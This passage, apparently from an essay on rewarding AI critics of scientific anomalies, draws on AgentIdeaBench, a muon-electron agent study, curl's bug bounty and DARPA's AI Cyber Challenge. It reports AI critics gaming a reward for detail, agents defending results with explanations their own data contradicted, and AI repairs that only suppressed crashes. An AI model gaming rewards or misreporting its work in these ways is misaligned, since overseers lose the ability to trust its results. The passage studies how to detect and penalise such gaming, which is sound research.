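If a critic reanalyses the data and doesn't find the effect, that is therefore weak evidence against it until the critic shows that the analysis could have detected it. The ANAIS-112 and COSINE-100 teams did this with their artificial signals. A judge could require the same of any critic that reports that an anomaly disappears on reanalysis.

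Fa and Culjak ran each agent once and practically told it which method to use, so their demonstration does not show how often an agent would do this unprompted. A weak association in a health survey is also not an anomaly in the sense of a conflict with established theory. But a critic rewarded whenever an effect disappears would not need such explicit instructions, because training would favour any analysis that made the effect disappear.

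Keeping records makes the search easier to detect. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent must record its plan for each experiment before running it. A critic based on a different model comments on the agent's proposed questions. Later, a reviewer from another company's model family re-runs the study from the records and checks that the plans came before the results. In all five reported runs, the critic's comments changed how the agent made its comparisons and measurements. The reviewer recomputed the results in every first draft and found problems of interpretation, which the agent then fixed.

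There were no runs without the critic or the reviewer, so it is unclear how much they improved the papers. Fujimura also cites Luo and colleagues, who found that selecting results after the fact is far easier to detect from an AI system's logs and code than from its finished paper. A judge who reads only the critic's report would see one clean analysis and not know that thirty others had been run.

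### Invented detail

Mo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) were building *AgentIdeaBench*, a test of research ideas, when they saw models exploit a reward for detail. Language models proposed hypotheses, and three AI critics scored each one from 1 to 10 on originality, feasibility, clarity, impact and specificity. To check the scoring, the researchers rewrote the ideas of landmark papers in the same format. An early version of the scoring gave the landmark ideas an average of 4.78, lower than the 5.20 average for the models' hypotheses.

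One reason was that the critics recognised the landmark ideas and marked them down as unoriginal. The other was what Mo and colleagues call "detail-density gaming". When scoring clarity and specificity, critics rewarded named entities and precise descriptions of well-known mechanisms, and strong models supplied plenty of both. The researchers changed the rules so that only precision about the new contribution counted and critics had to judge originality against retrieved papers. Seven award-winning papers then averaged 7.71, while the best model averaged 6.33.

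The final version of the AI critics followed seven rounds of revision, so it is not surprising that it ranks good papers highly. In a small study of 100 pairs of computer science ideas, the critics agreed with the majority of human raters 77 percent of the time. They agreed 96 percent of the time on the 27 pairs with a clear difference in score, and about 70 percent of the time on the other 73.

Mo and colleagues also asked for each idea as a single paragraph because, in their view, forms with many fields reward models for filling in every field. A judge who gives the critic separate fields for the faulty component, the direction of the error and its size should expect the critic to fill in all three. When the models could search the literature, their proposals scored 0.58 points higher on specificity and 1.21 points higher on feasibility, but no higher on originality. A critic with a search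 tool could likewise describe in detail how optical connectors fail without having any evidence that this one did.

*AgentIdeaBench* concerns untested ideas, but the agents in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* already had data that could refute their explanations. The agents had to find a way to distinguish muons from electrons in a simulated detector buried in ice, using the arrival times of the light these particles produce. In 4 of 20 episodes with Claude Opus 4.6, and 3 of 8 with two Gemini models, the agent got a result that looked right and defended it with a physical explanation that its own data contradicted.

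Three of the Claude agents wrongly concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial flash than muons. They had measured the share of light that arrived in the first fifth or quarter of each event's duration, and at 10 metres from the detector they found 92 percent for electrons and 69 percent for muons. But at that distance the detector registers about eight times as many photons from an electron, and a few late ones lengthen the event, so nearly all the others fall into its first quarter. If the agents had counted the light in the first nanosecond instead, they would have found 37 percent for muons and 17 percent for electrons, the opposite of what their explanation implied. At 25 metres, where the detector registers about the same number of photons from both particles, the difference they had relied on disappeared.

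Another agent was given a false hint about which particle gives more early light, and correctly rejected it because the data disagreed. But it then defended its own choice of measurement by claiming that muon light is spread over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, when its own table gave 6.73. An agent can evidently doubt someone else's explanation without checking its own as carefully, so a critic that is good at finding faults in a claimant's work may still need another critic to check what it says.

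The paper proposes a check that closely resembles a predicted signature. Someone uses the agent's stated mechanism to work out which particle should have the larger value under conditions the agent did not use to justify its claim, then checks whether it does. This exposed four of the seven bad explanations. The researcher caught the other three only by calculating a better measurement that he already knew about, which would not be possible for a real anomaly. He also designed both checks after classifying the episodes, so catching all seven is not a fair estimate of how well the checks would do on new episodes. All the episodes come from one simulated detector, and one person classified them.

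Instructing the agents to challenge their own conclusions had mixed results. None of the five Claude episodes with this step had this fault, compared with three of five under the open-ended instructions, but both Gemini episodes with the step had it.

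## Bug bounties that pay only for demonstrated flaws

Long before anyone trained an AI critic, software projects ran bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report security flaws in a program. Releasing a program amounts to claiming that it works, so the developers are roughly the claimants and the person who reports a flaw is the critic. A bounty pays nothing for the report "There is a bug somewhere", even though that is true of almost every large program.

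Some bounties demand more proof than others. The curl project paid for security flaws that its own developers confirmed. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition, an AI system scored for finding a flaw only if it supplied an input that crashed the program.

### Fifteen percent, then five

curl is a free program for moving data over the internet. Phones, cars and televisions contain it, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, puts the number of installations at about thirty billion in *The pressure* (2026). The project opened its bounty in April 2019 and closed it at the end of January 2026. By then it had confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000, according to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty*.

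For the first five years, Stenberg thought the bounty was a great success. In *curl bug-bounty stats*, written around late 2024, he counted 477 reports. The team had confirmed 73 of them, about 15 percent, as vulnerabilities. Another 92 described real bugs that did not threaten security, and 311 did not describe bugs. The average payment was $1,220. Stenberg asked people to confirm findings from scanners or AI systems before reporting them, but the team had no good automatic way to check whether they had.

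He wrote that "the better crap we get, the worse the problem gets." Most bad reports took only minutes to dismiss, but the long, plausible ones took longer.

In 2025 the problem got much worse. Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that by early July only about 5 percent of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine, and about 20 percent were "AI slop", or careless AI-written text. Each report occupied three or four people for between 30 minutes and three hours. If a false report takes three people half an hour, the team spends 8.5 person-hours on false reports for every flaw it confirms when 15 percent of reports are genuine, and 28.5 when only 5 percent are.

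A Swedish electronics news site, quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, reported that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports. But bad reports took almost no effort to send. At the average payment, a report with a 5 percent chance of being genuine had an expected value of $61 to its sender. HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, lowered a user's reputation for a false report, but the user could open a new account the following week.

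If the project had charged a $65 fee and refunded it only for genuine reports, someone whose report had a 5 percent chance of being genuine would have lost slightly on average, while someone with a 50 percent chance would still have gained about $578. Stenberg rejected the idea because collecting money from people in many countries is a lot of work, and because a fee might keep out some who had found real flaws. He stopped the payments instead. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's notice, in which the project blames the bounty for giving people "too strong incentives" to make up problems.

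### After the money stopped

Reports fell at first, although Stenberg wrote in his weekly letter of 12 February 2026 that some slop still arrived. In March the project returned to HackerOne, which it had left when the bounty closed, but did not resume the payments. Stenberg noticed a change from then on, and wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem. By late May the team was getting more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025, and the quality was higher than ever.

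The evidence that removing the reward improved the critics is weak, because almost every report now involved AI, and the AI tools were improving at the same time. Money alone also doesn't explain the sharp rise in reports, since Ruby, Node and Rails paid bounties too and had seen no comparable increase in 2025.

Good reports were exhausting too. In May, twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, a record for the project. Stenberg gave the number as eighteen in his letter of 12 June. He was working longer hours than ever and was worried about his colleagues.

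Some of this work was deciding whether a real bug mattered. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) describes an AI scan with 45 findings, of which the team judged 5 to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs and 4 to be mistaken. A judge who paid for any genuine defect would find such a scan impressive. Detectors also have genuine defects that do not explain the anomaly being investigated. OPERA's fast oscillator, for example, had been hiding part of the anomaly.

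*Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* explains that from 26 October 2026 the project asked people to report less serious vulnerabilities publicly and kept only serious ones private. Serious reports still came in without a bounty. Stenberg shortened one release cycle in 2026 because of a report of a high-severity flaw, a rating the project had given only twice since 2021. People may report flaws out of pride or because they use curl themselves, but someone training an AI critic can't rely on such motives.

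### An input that crashes the program

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. In the final, systems built by seven teams worked for about 143 hours without human help. They searched real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws.

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) required a system to submit a "proof of vulnerability" to score for a flaw. This consisted of input data and the name of the small test program that should receive it. An input that reliably caused a crash earned up to 2 points, while a written description of the flaw earned nothing. A working repair earned up to 6 points. Both rewards shrank by up to half as the deadline approached.

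The organisers' computers first checked that each submission was complete, then ran it. After the deadline, the organisers tested each repair against every crashing input that any team or organiser had produced for that flaw, so a repair that handled only its own system's input would fail. They also reserved the right to have people review the results.

Inaccurate submissions reduced a system's score on the task in question. If a fraction $r$ of its submissions were accurate, the organisers multiplied its points by

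$$1-(1-r)^4.$$

| Share of submissions that are accurate | Share of points kept |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 40% | 87% |
| 15% | 48% |
| 5% | 19% |

The last two rows correspond to the shares of genuine reports that curl received before and during the flood.

This penalty is small for occasional mistakes. Suppose a system has ten accurate submissions worth 40 points on one task. Ten inaccurate ones would lower its score by 2.5 points, or 0.25 each, an eighth of what a crash can earn. Ten more inaccurate submissions would lower it by another 5.4.

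However, a system with no points on a task can guess freely because it has none to lose. This would be a serious weakness in a rule for critics of anomalies, who usually start each case with no points. The signature rule avoids it because its penalty can take a critic below zero. DARPA allowed negative scores only for claims that certain submissions concerned the same flaw. A wrong claim subtracted as many points as a correct one would have added.

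### What the systems found

In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and repaired 43 (68 percent). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced 11 repairs for such flaws. The average cost was about $152 per task (DARPA, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense*, 2025, for all these figures). *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) later counted 25 unplanted flaws and 12 repairs.

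The accuracy penalty decided second place. Before penalties, two companies, Theori and Trail of Bits, had 227.0 and 220.0 points. Theori lost 16.3 points, largely because only 32 percent of its repairs counted as accurate, and Trail of Bits lost 0.6. Theori therefore finished third and won $1.5 million instead of the $3 million second prize.

Automatic checks also missed many faulty repairs. Zhang and colleagues gave the crashing inputs to two AI coding agents, which used a model from early 2025, and asked for repairs. In 110 cases a repair passed every automatic check, but human reviewers found that the repair was wrong in 46 of them. Some repairs only suppressed the crash, for example by limiting how many times a loop could run without fixing the reason it never ended. The model time cost about $341, and the review took two person-weeks.

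A repair to a detector can mislead people in the same way. If an anomaly disappears after someone replaces a cable, the cause might have been the cable or a clock that restarted during the work. Putting the old cable back would help show which.

### True warnings without a demonstration

In the 2024 semifinal, a system could score for a repair only if it had also demonstrated the flaw. Zhang and colleagues explain that this held back systems that were good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them, so DARPA dropped the requirement for the final. There, a system could repair a flaw it only suspected and score if anyone else had demonstrated it. If nobody had, the repair earned nothing and counted as inaccurate, even if the flaw was real.

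DARPA also tested how well systems could judge a warning that came without a crashing input. The organisers sent out 13 such warnings, 8 true and 5 false, and offered up to 1 point for each correct verdict. Trail of Bits' system gave a verdict only when a crash it had found matched the warning, so it gave only one verdict, which was correct. The system from a team called 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on a language model's judgement and got 10 right, not much better than the 8 it would have got by calling every warning true.

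No system demonstrated the other nine planted flaws. In one program, a shallow fault kept stalling the tests before they could reach deeper ones. At least one team could have claimed another flaw, which caused a crash only on the second run. The organisers ran inputs 100 times by default, but some systems ran theirs once, saw no crash and discarded a correct demonstration. A critic looking for an intermittent fault in a detector could easily make the same mistake.

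| | curl bounty, until January 2026 | AI Cyber Challenge final |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks a report | Three or four developers | The organisers, mostly by computer |
| What a false report costs its sender | Some reputation | A share of any points on that task |
| What a true warning earns without a demonstration | The full payment, if the developers can confirm it | Up to 1 point for judging a warning the organisers supply, or up to 6 for a repair if someone else demonstrates the flaw |

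curl's terms were kinder to a critic who was right but could not prove it, because the developers would do the rest of the work. Unfortunately, they had to do the same work for critics who were wrong.

### When a test takes months

A program is unusually easy to test. Anyone can copy it and run it again under the same conditions, and its developers can search old versions to find when a flaw first appeared. Nobody could rerun the OPERA detector as it was in 2009, and DAMA's detectors have stopped running.

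If one suggestion in twenty is right, someone has to test twenty on average to find a fault. That takes 20 minutes for software that can be tested in a minute, but five years for a detector that needs three months of new data per test. A laboratory therefore has to penalize wrong explanations far more heavily than DARPA did, or find a faster test.

The lack of a demonstration is also much weaker evidence against a flaw in physics than in software. The seven systems together demonstrated six out of every seven planted flaws, so if they all search a similar program and find nothing, the odds that it contains a particular flaw of that kind fall by a factor of seven. When nobody can test a detector, the lack of a demonstration doesn't change the odds that it has a fault. Refusing to pay for undemonstrated warnings does fairly little harm in software, but in physics it would discourage critics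 from discussing the instruments that are hardest to check.

Even so, a laboratory could copy the way curl handles proposed changes to its code. Each change goes through about 200 automatic checks before a person reviews it, and Stenberg says the project has had no flood of bad ones. The laboratory could require a critic to show that its explanation reproduces the anomaly in a simulation and agrees with the existing logs before anyone opens a detector. The heated-target explanation of OPERA's result would probably have failed these checks, because heating had too little effect on the target.

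Penalizing false reports should be easier with AI critics than it was for curl. A model in training cannot open a new account or dispute a payment, so most of Stenberg's practical objections to a fee don't apply. But a penalty may still silence a critic that is right.

Even with an accurate critic, a laboratory may need to limit the number of tests. Stenberg wants to be able to limit how often people submit reports, and a laboratory with only one detector has more reason to set a limit. It could allow each critic two tests a year, for example, which would encourage the critic to save them for its most promising explanations.

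Physicists could also adopt DARPA's practice of testing a repair against everyone's crashing inputs. A critic's explanation should have to fit the evidence that other critics and the claimant have collected, as well as the signature the critic chose. For instance, a critic who blamed OPERA's clock for the early neutrinos would also have had to account for the muons that reached LVD.
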